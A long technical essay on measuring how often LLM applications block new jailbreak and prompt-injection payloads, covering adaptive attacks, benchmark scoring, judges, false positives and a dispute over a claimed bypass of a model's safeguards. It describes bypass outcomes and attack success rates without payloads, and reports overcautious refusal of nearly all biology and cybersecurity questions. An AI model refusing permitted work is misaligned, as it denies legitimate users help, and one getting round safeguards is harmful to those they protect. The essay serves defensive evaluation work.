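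Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as little as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 2 percent of the fixed attacks and 96 percent of the adaptive ones. PIGuard did best among the separate filters but still failed 71 percent of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

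Nasr and colleagues argue that fixed test sets are small and that defences overfit to them, often because the developers trained on similar attacks. This is convincing, because the same defence performed much worse when only the attacker changed. It also explains why a high block rate on known payloads is weak evidence about new ones. But the study does not measure first exposure. A success rate of 96 percent means that the attacker eventually broke 96 percent of the cases, perhaps after many failures, so a defence with that result could still block most new payloads on first exposure.

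The study also gave attackers generous conditions. It assumed ample computing power because it aimed to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. When the researchers attacked filters automatically, they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each try, which a bank would never show its customers. That advantage doesn't fully explain the attackers' success, since the human participants succeeded with limited feedback. Still, effort matters to an operator, because making attacks harder is one possible justification for a target. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and they warn that their figures are not comparable across defences because they kept each defence's original test.

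Developers have since begun to report adaptive tests. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade succeeded in 7.03 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 0.56 percent against Opus 5. Adding probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions, reduced the figure for Opus 5 to 0.18 percent and the number of scenarios that failed from 13 to 4. The improvement is large, but Shade had practised on earlier models, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones. Those figures are shares of attempts, so they are not comparable with the 90 percent and more that Nasr and colleagues found, which counts cases that the attacker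 eventually broke.

### Gray Swan's fifteen attacks

The prompt-injection scores in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* depend heavily on the number of tries. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes the score as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, so a model fails if any one of them works. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest score, 2.3 percent, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has the highest, 94.3 percent, according to iAfrica.

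If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, a model with a score of 94.3 percent would still block about 83 percent of them individually. By the same calculation, an application that blocked 80 percent of single attacks, as the bank's assistant did, would have a score of 96.5 percent, slightly worse than the worst model in the tracker. The assistant would therefore seem much more effective if the bank published its block rate instead of this score.

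The number of attempts varies across the tracker's tests. Gray Swan scores safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by the "chance of a break within one attempt", and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7 percent for chemical misuse and 6.2 percent for biological misuse. These figures are not directly comparable with Argon's 2.3 percent, which measures injections over 15 attempts rather than jailbreaks in one.

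The injection benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card is probably the tracker's benchmark or an earlier edition of it, since both report success within 15 attempts. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. In that competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models and succeeded in 0.5 to 8.5 percent of attempts, depending on the model. For the benchmark, the organisers removed duplicates and selected attacks that worked on several models, so these attacks are stronger than a typical new payload.

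The attacks may not be new to the models, either. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but it built this benchmark in partnership with model developers, and the competition paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Some defenders could have obtained the attacks before they last updated their models. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. The scores are useful for comparing models under repeated attack, but they don't measure how often applications block attacks on first exposure.

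### Three figures to report together

An operator should publish the share of new payloads blocked on the first try, the share blocked on all *k* repeats, and the share of harmful requests that an adapting attacker failed to get answered. The results in this table are invented.

| Figure | What the tester does | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at the first try | Sends each new payload once, in a fresh conversation | 40 of 50 (80%) |
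| Blocked on all ten tries | Sends each payload nine more times to the same frozen version | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Withheld from an adapting attacker | Gives a skilled attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 20 harmful requests | 7 of 20 (35%) |

The drop from 40 to 33 means that seven of the assistant's blocks were partly luck. If the bank measured only the first try, it couldn't tell those seven payloads from the ones that the assistant always blocks, and nobody would write a fix for them. The repeats have to run on a frozen copy in which nothing carries over from one try to the next. Otherwise a filter that learns online, or an account ban, would improve the result for reasons unrelated to the payload.

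For the adapting attacker, the tester counts requests, because the attacker keeps changing the payload. The figure is meaningful only if the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had, what he could see of the defence's reactions, and whether he had practised on the same system. The ban should stay on in this test, since a real attacker would face it too, and the tester should record how many accounts the attacker used up.

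## What counts as a block

At the end of the quarter, the bank's tester has records of 50 first exposures and must mark each as blocked or not blocked. Most are easy to mark because the customer received either a standard refusal or a full answer. In the harder cases, the assistant broke off halfway through an answer, gave advice too vague to use, or answered in full and closed the account an hour later.

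An application blocks a payload if no prohibited help reaches the user. Prohibited help is any help with the original request that the operator's policy, written before the test, requires the application to withhold. The score shouldn't depend on which part of the application withheld the help, because the customer doesn't care.

### Seven outcomes

| What happens | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The input filter stops the message | Blocked |
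| The model refuses | Blocked |
| The output filter cuts off the answer | Blocked, unless prohibited help has already appeared on the screen |
| The application passes the message to a weaker model | Depends on what the weaker model answers |
| The assistant gives a useless answer | Blocked if the answer is evasive, not blocked if it is a detailed but faulty attempt |
| The assistant answers in part | Not blocked if the part is prohibited help in its own right |
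| The assistant answers fully and monitoring flags it later | Not blocked |

Many applications display an answer while the model is still writing it. If an output filter stops the answer after three of five steps, the user has already seen those three, even though the saved conversation may contain only a refusal. The tester should therefore record what appeared on the screen.

Some applications respond to a suspicious message by switching models. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has its less capable model Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. The tester then has to judge what Opus 4.8 wrote. The result can also depend on how the user connects. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, while developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

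An answer can be useless because it is evasive or because it is wrong. If the assistant plays along with a story but never gives the money-laundering advice requested, it has withheld the help, and the tester should count a block. If it gives a detailed scheme that happens not to work, the tester should count a failure to block, because no safeguard caused the mistake and a better model might not make it. Similarly, labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run.

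Safeguards can also weaken an answer by design. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had a hidden limit on how much it helped users develop advanced language models, and that Anthropic later apologised and made the limit visible. A deliberately weakened answer counts as a block if it contains nothing prohibited. But testers can recognise one only by comparing it with an unrestricted answer, and legitimate users who get one don't know to complain.

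Partial answers cause the most disagreement. Schwinn and colleagues graded replies from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and treated 3 and above as harmful. Grade 3 covers relevant information with significant caveats or gaps. Wang and colleagues' comparison of guardrails counted only a 5 on its own scale. A reply that gives half the help could therefore count as a successful attack in one study and a block in the other. The bank's tester should ask whether the part the application gave would break the policy on its own. For example, one usable step for laundering money would break it, but a general description of money laundering would not.

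If monitoring flags a full answer only after the user has received it, the tester should record a failure and note separately how long detection took. Late detection is still useful because closing an account can stop an attacker who needs more sessions. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

### Testing the whole application

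Researchers often test a filter by itself, which takes fewer resources and shows exactly which part needs repair. But the result can't be used as the application's block rate. A filter may miss payloads that then fail at the model, as with Wang and colleagues' Bengali questions. It may also catch payloads that would have failed anyway.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested content filters against jailbreak attacks in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics). They merged existing benchmarks into 417 harmful prompts from ten categories and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then ran ten published attacks against seven models, though not every attack on every model. Six filters inspected the prompts, and five of them also inspected the replies. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful.

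Attacks that usually succeeded against an unfiltered model succeeded much less often against the filters. An automated search method called TAP succeeded in 98 percent of cases against Mistral-7B, a small open model. Only 8 percent of its attempts escaped the filter LlamaGuard at both stages, although 28 percent escaped OpenAI's moderation filter and 55 percent escaped InjecGuard. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every technique they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice. They also conclude that developers of filters with high detection rates should now concentrate on reducing false positives.

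Their results for another attack, ReNeLLM, show how much the score depends on what the tester includes. The table gives the outcome against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter.

| What the tester counts | Share of attempts stopped |
|---|---|
| Input filter alone | 34% |
| Input filter and harmless replies from the model | 47% |
| Input filter and output filter | 75% |

The whole application's block rate must be at least 75 percent, because some of the attempts that got past both filters may have drawn harmless replies. A tester who looked only at the input filter would have reported less than half that rate.

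The study's main tables give a pass rate rather than this whole-application rate. The pass rate is the share of harmful attempts that neither filter detected, whether or not the model's reply was harmful. For the DrAttack attack on Llama-2-7B, the pass rate with OpenAI's filter was 40 percent, but the attack had succeeded in only 14 percent of cases with no filter. Most of the attempts that passed must therefore have failed to get a harmful reply from the model.

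The "at least one filter" result also relies on picking the best of six filters after the results are known, whereas an operator has to choose its filters before the new payloads arrive. All ten attacks were public, and in the main tests none of them adapted to the filter. When Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept searching until the reply also passed OpenAI's filter, its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4 to 88.3 percent. They stress that this is still below the 97.6 percent they measured without a filter, and that the attack needed more work. But the average number of search rounds rose only from about 2 to 3.4, which is little extra work for an automated attacker.

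### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a disagreement about what counts as getting past a safeguard contributed to the withdrawal of a commercial model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to keep the public from using the model's hacking skills, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release generally without protection.

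Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that this did not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources.

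Anthropic was right that overcoming a refusal doesn't prove that the application failed. But the classifiers may not have detected the request, so the fact that they weren't defeated doesn't show that the application blocked it. That depends on the content of the answers, which Anthropic says was harmless. Its point about other models is weaker, because if Opus 4.8 had produced prohibited help as the fallback, the application would still have delivered it.

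Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and then with the Treasury secretary. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without its approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

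Anthropic argued that the bypass was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as "narrow" and "non-universal" because it opened up a small set of behaviours rather than a wide range of hacking skills. The statement adds that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

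The government saw the bypass as a threat to national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the guardrails separated the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking capabilities, and that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

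The government's alarm was arguably reasonable, because a few successful examples show only the least that a technique can do, and officials could not know on 12 June what else it might unlock. The exploit code also seems to be something Anthropic meant to block. In a list that the company published after the model's return, exploit development is among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, while finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is a low-risk activity that they block only in part. The failure is less serious because weaker models could write the same code, but it still does not count as a block.

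The controls are poor evidence of how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, because officials had other worries. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects them to suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99 percent of cases. It says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information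 that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that government testers at CAISI agree that its safeguards are extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained the classifier on the technique it was testing, so the 99 percent is not a first-exposure block rate. It also doesn't quite measure how often users are denied help, because a request blocked by Fable 5 goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could reproduce the demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help.

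### Three definitions and three block rates

The parties to the dispute published no formula for a block rate, but their arguments imply different ones. Suppose a tester sends 100 new payloads to an application like Fable 5. The application gives no substantive answer to 70. For 10 it gives general information that anyone can look up, for 12 it gives help that the policy prohibits but weaker public models also provide, and for 8 it gives prohibited help that no other public model can provide.

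| What counts as a failure | Whose argument it resembles | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any substantive answer | Pliny's | 70% |
| Any help that the policy prohibits | The government's | 80% |
| Only help beyond other public models | Anthropic's | 92% |

The policy is the best basis for the measure. Counting every substantive answer as a failure to block would penalise the application for repeating an encyclopedia. If only help beyond what other models provide counted as a failure, the block rate would rise whenever a competitor released a better model, even if the application hadn't changed. Most operators also have their own reasons to refuse. The bank doesn't want its assistant to explain how to launder money, even if a search engine would. A severity assessment should cover how much the help adds to an attacker's existing tools, and Anthropic has proposed a scale for severity.

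Anthropic has defined "jailbreak" inconsistently. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must deliver meaningful help with a high-risk activity, but *Redeploying Fable 5* also applies the word to "minor" bypasses that reach only low-risk behaviour. Techzine, a technology news site, agreed that Amazon's finding was minor at most, but objected to Anthropic laying the groundwork for rules that may bind the whole industry. An operator that scores its own application has the same conflict of interest, so it should finalise its list of prohibited help before the test and publish the list with the result.

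The list also needs a version number. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that this later model may find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. A payload that got a model to find a vulnerability could therefore count as a bypass in June and as an ordinary request a few months later.

### How testers judge the replies

The cheapest judge is a program that searches the reply for certain phrases. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which such a program reported a large number of successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper uses Bayes' rule to explain why this happens. Let π be the share of attacks that really succeed, η the chance that the judge flags a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a harmless reply. The share of flagged replies that are real successes is then

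πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ).

The paper puts η at roughly 0.9 and φ at roughly 0.3 for common phrase-matching programs. If 10 percent of attacks succeed, the program flags 9 percent of replies correctly and another 27 percent wrongly, so three quarters of the reported jailbreaks are false. The tester would then report a block rate of 64 percent for an application that actually blocks 90 percent. This error grows as the application improves, because there are more harmless replies to misjudge.

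Model judges read for meaning, but they can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general models prompted to act as judges. The classifier caught 97 percent of the replies that people considered harmful, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. The general models missed between 35 and 94 percent of the harmful replies. Gao's figures can be used to calculate the block rate that each judge would have produced from the same replies.

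| Judge | Replies judged harmful | Resulting block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | 55% |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 47% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 97% |

Stronger models with better instructions would probably do better, and Gao did not tune the instructions. Still, an operator could shift its score by 50 percentage points without changing its application.

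Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks make judging harder. They collected 6,642 human labels for replies to five kinds of attack, and the accuracy of four specialised judges often fell to near chance. Their sample is harder than usual, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Still, it shows that an attack that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the reply the judge scores highest can seem to succeed only because it selects replies the judge got wrong.

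Block rates from two applications may not be comparable even when the same judge scores both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can differ between systems and between attacks. For example, an attack that adds nonsense text may produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones. Operators can correct a block rate for judge error, but only if they know the judge's error rates for their own application and for the kinds of payload in the test.

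Rubrics make judging more consistent by breaking the verdict into smaller questions. In Scale AI's Fortress benchmark, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt. Three model judges answer them, and a reply's harm score is the percentage of questions that a majority answers yes. The average of these scores doesn't show how many replies failed, because an average of 20 percent could mean that one reply in five was fully harmful or that every reply was slightly harmful. To calculate a block rate, the tester has to decide which answers make a reply a failure. For the bank, a yes to "Does the reply give a usable way to avoid a money-laundering check?" should be enough.

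People also make mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 assignments by hired labellers and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts. But a first-exposure test of 50 payloads is small enough for people to read every reply, which avoids most of the problems with automatic judges. Two reviewers can apply the rubric separately, without knowing which version of the application produced each reply, and a third can settle disagreements. The bank needs a model judge only for larger jobs, such as marking the 500 replies from sending each payload ten times, and can check that judge against replies people have already marked.

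### False positives and rare attacks

A block rate needs a false-positive rate beside it. When Xin and colleagues tested Prompt Guard on plain prompts without jailbreaks, it flagged all of the harmful ones and all of the harmless ones. It also had some of the best detection rates in their tests with jailbreaks, so those rates alone would have made it look excellent.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones, because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the application blocks 80 percent of attacks and 2 percent of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and the application blocks 80 of them. It also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, so only about 4 percent of the requests it blocks are attacks.

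If *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks stopped and *f* the false-positive rate, then

legitimate requests blocked per attack stopped = f(1 − a) / (d × a).

Raising detection from 80 to 100 percent would reduce the number of legitimate questions blocked per attack stopped only from 25 to 20, while halving the false-positive rate to 1 percent would reduce it to about 12. The bank receives fewer attacks, 50 for every 100,000 legitimate questions, so with the same 80 percent detection and 2 percent false-positive rate it would block 50 customers' questions for each attack stopped.

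The next table applies the formula to five of the filters that Xin and colleagues tested, assuming one attack per 1,000 requests.

| Filter | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged per harmful one detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% | 65 |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 62 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 128 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 124 |
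| o3, a reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 141 |

The figures in the last column are worse than an operator would see on ordinary traffic, because each harmless prompt in the study shares its topic with a harmful one. In the study, o3 detects the most but also raises the most false alarms per attack. The operator should measure its false-positive rate on a sample of its own users' requests, using the same version and settings as in the test of new payloads.

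Whether 25 wrong blocks per attack is too many depends on how much harm each error does. A customer who gets a refusal when asking about a frozen account can phone the bank. A successful request for help with a weapon could do far more damage than thousands of refusals, which would justify many more wrong blocks per attack.

### The safety margin

Anthropic chooses such a ratio when it sets its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. A classifier typically scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold widens the margin.

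A wide margin should be especially useful against new payloads. Suppose an undisguised harmful request scores 0.9 and a new disguise lowers its score to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 lets the payload through, but a threshold of 0.2 stops it. The lower threshold also blocks every legitimate request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. An operator can therefore raise its first-exposure block rate without the classifier getting any better at telling attacks from legitimate requests.

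When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but their wide margin affected some subjects much more than others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found refusal rates of nearly 100 percent on biology and cybersecurity questions. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

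Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Anthropic also reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, which it attributes partly to its decision to allow searching for vulnerabilities. That policy change turns some former false positives into permitted requests, so the 60 percent figure does not measure the classifier's accuracy alone.

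If a tester counts it as a block when a weaker fallback model gives an attacker a harmless answer, the tester should also count it as a loss when a legitimate user gets the weaker model. Vals AI's results on a set of graduate-level science questions show how large that loss could be. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when fallback answers from Opus 4.8 counted and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. The loss on that test was small for users with access to the fallback and large for everyone else.

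The bank can calculate how many more legitimate questions a wider margin would block. If a lower threshold raised the assistant's block rate from 80 to 90 percent and its false-positive rate from 1 to 4 percent, the assistant would stop five more of the quarter's 50 payloads and block 3,000 more legitimate questions, or 600 for each additional payload stopped.

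## How to gather payloads the application has not met

If the bank scores only the payloads attackers send, it learns its first-exposure block rate a quarter late. It needs another source of new payloads to test the assistant before launch or to choose between two guardrails. A tester can freeze the defence and wait for new payloads to appear, withhold known ones from a guardrail's training, write fresh ones, or get them from outside researchers. Each source yields more of some kinds of payload than others, so the same assistant's block rate can differ between sources.

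### Freezing the defence and waiting

In a frozen test, the tester saves a copy of the application and collects payloads that first appear after that date. The tester then removes near-duplicates and sends each remaining payload to the saved copy once, along with legitimate requests from the same period. Since the copy is older than the payloads, it can't contain a fix for any of them.

Antivirus testers developed this method and call it a retrospective or proactive test. According to the antivirus company ESET, a paper on the idea that Igor Muttik of McAfee presented in 2001 inspired Andreas Clementi of the testing lab AV-Comparatives to run such tests. In another early attempt, described in *Retrospective Testing* (2002), Marx archived more than a year of updates for about 20 virus scanners so that he could run old versions against newer viruses. Marketing departments claimed that their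 scanners caught up to 95 percent of new viruses, but Marx thought 15 to 55 percent was more realistic for most products.

In Marx's preliminary results, virus scanners caught fewer new viruses the longer they had gone without an update. Scanners three months out of date caught an average of 86 percent of new macro viruses, which hide in office documents, and 57 percent of new viruses that infect Windows programs. Scanners six months out of date caught 75 and 37 percent. The kind of malware mattered even more, because the scanners three months out of date caught only 19 percent of new worms, backdoors and Trojan horses. A frozen test of a language-model application should therefore report how long after the freeze each payload appeared and which technique it used.

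AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) applied the method on a much larger scale. The lab froze 20 products and tested them on malicious files that appeared over the next eight days. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) and *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) used far fewer files. In 2014 the lab kept only one file per variant so that vendors could check the results in a reasonable time.

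| Date of the freeze | Products | New malicious files | Share stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2010 | 20 | 27,271 | 11–63% | 1–193 |
| 7 March 2014 | 13 | 1,200 | 57–98% | 1–16 |
| 3 March 2015 | 12 | 1,463 | 47–99% | 1–77 |

We can't conclude from these figures that antivirus products improved between 2010 and 2014, because the lab changed its test. In 2010 it only scanned the files, but in the later tests it also ran the ones the scanner had missed, to see whether the product would stop them while they ran. This is similar to the difference between testing an input filter and testing a whole application.

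In 2010 two products, eScan and K7, each stopped 50 percent of the new files, but eScan raised one false alarm and K7 raised 193, so AV-Comparatives gave K7 a lower award. Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that AV-Comparatives had also lowered Avira's award for false alarms a year earlier, even though Avira led the detection table by some margin.

In these tests, AV-Comparatives gave a product half credit for asking the user whether to let a suspicious file run. In a jailbreak test, a warning that the user can dismiss deserves no credit, because the user is the attacker. The scoring rule can change results considerably. In 2015 Emsisoft stopped 777 of the 1,463 files by itself and asked the user about another 667, which earned it 76 percent. It would have scored 53 percent with no credit for asking and 99 percent with full credit.

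The main objection to frozen tests is that many products now depend on a live connection to their maker. *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), a guide from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), records the argument that cloud services make such tests impossible, or at least prevent testers from proving that a product would have missed a threat on the day it appeared. AV-Comparatives called this a "marketing excuse" and replied that cloud services mostly block files that somebody has already identified, and that some cloud-dependent products took weeks to detect every file in its test even when online.

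If a guardrail runs at the bank and downloads new rules, the tester can freeze it by switching off the downloads. This doesn't work for a model or guardrail that runs entirely on the supplier's computers, because disconnecting it leaves nothing to test. Unless the supplier agrees to keep an old version available, the bank has to send each payload to the live application as soon as the payload appears and log the versions that were running.

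A tester also needs payloads with reliable dates. Piet and colleagues note that most jailbreak datasets have none. They used archived snapshots of the JailbreakChat website to sample jailbreaks for each day from February to December 2023. Their stream contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries. The harmless queries need dates too, because ordinary users' questions change over time, and a filter not updated after February may raise more false alarms in December.

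Frozen tests can mislead because a payload that surfaces after the freeze may have circulated privately for years. AV-Comparatives found in 2010 that some vendors had seen certain files months or even years before the same files reached other vendors' systems. The results also arrive late. AV-Comparatives froze the products in February and published in June, by which time their makers had updated them many times. Marx reports complaints from antivirus researchers that such tests describe only the past. He answered that people can learn from history, which is fair if the maker still builds its defences in the same way. A bank that has since replaced its guardrail can learn little from the old one's score.

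### Leaving out a technique or a dataset

A developer who doesn't want to wait can make old payloads new to a guardrail by withholding them from its training. To test role play, for example, the developer removes every role-play payload from the training data, including those that combine role play with another technique, then trains the guardrail and tests it on the removed payloads. Repeating this for each technique gives a block rate for each one, measured on a guardrail trained without it.

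The usual procedure is weaker. Developers mix all their examples, set aside a random fifth for testing and train on the rest, so nearly every test example closely resembles some of the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates a classifier's score. It combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, as well as ordinary emails and questions. The classifiers read a language model's internal signals as it processes a prompt.

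Fomin trained each classifier on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, a procedure called Leave-One-Dataset-Out. He measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The classifier therefore ranked 88 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the wrong order on the left-out datasets, compared with 4 in 1,000 on random splits. Across four models from three families, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

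The classifiers probably learned, in part, to recognise where a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets in the final comparison (Fomin merged two that were very similar), six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises a dataset's formatting can often get the label right without detecting the attack. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right up to 96.6 percent of the time. The gap also appears in five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower when Fomin left the dataset out. He also removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and the AUC barely changed, so he doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

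False alarms also rose. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of harmless emails from the energy company Enron when it had been trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4 percent when it had not. A bank whose customers write differently from the people in public datasets could see a similar increase.

The classifier's results varied widely between datasets, which a single average does not show. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, the classifier caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench but only 42.8 percent of HarmBench, although both contain plainly harmful requests. Results also depended on the underlying model. The classifier caught 98.9 percent of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, but none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

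A strict test withholds both the attack technique and the source dataset from training. When Fomin withheld one dataset at a time, his classifier's accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71.1 percent. It fell to 44.6 percent when he withheld the whole category, because AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other and training on one had prepared the classifier for the other. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy by only one point. Fomin points out that the evaluation of TaskTracker, an earlier detector, withheld types of attack from training but took its test examples from the same datasets, which leaves the formatting as a clue.

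This design is inexpensive and repeatable, and it can show a guardrail's maker which techniques need attention, but it is a poor substitute for new payloads. The withheld datasets are public, so the developer may have designed the guardrail with those attacks in mind, and the underlying model may already have been trained on them. Fomin warns that a small gap doesn't show that a classifier can withstand attackers who adapt. The design also tests only the part that the developer can retrain. A bank that rents its guardrail can't run this test itself, but it can ask the maker for the results.

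### Writing fresh prompts

A tester who writes a new payload knows that nobody has already written a rule for it. Antivirus testers have argued for decades about whether this justifies creating malware. According to AMTSO's guide, the argument for doing so is that only the tester's own samples are certain to be unknown to every vendor. The arguments against are that invented malware may not resemble what criminals use, and that real malware is plentiful, with more than 45,000 unique samples a day in 2009. The argument about plentiful real samples is weaker for jailbreaks, because an application like the bank's assistant might meet only 50 new payloads in a quarter. The guide also describes testers who turn 1,000 samples into 10,000 by repackaging each one ten ways. This adds almost no information, and neither does automatically rewording jailbreaks.

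In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails, from makers including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2 to 49.7 percent. Young concludes that guardrail evaluations should rank the ability to generalise above overall accuracy, and suggests that some guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts.

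These figures measure accuracy rather than block rate, so they count harmless prompts that the guardrail correctly allowed as well as harmful ones that it flagged. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed every message would score 38 percent on the public set and 7 percent on the new set, a gap of about 32 points unrelated to novelty.

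Young also gives each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate how many harmful prompts it flagged in each set. The last two columns give ranges because a guardrail could have been right about none to all ten of the harmless new prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
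|---|---|---|---|---|
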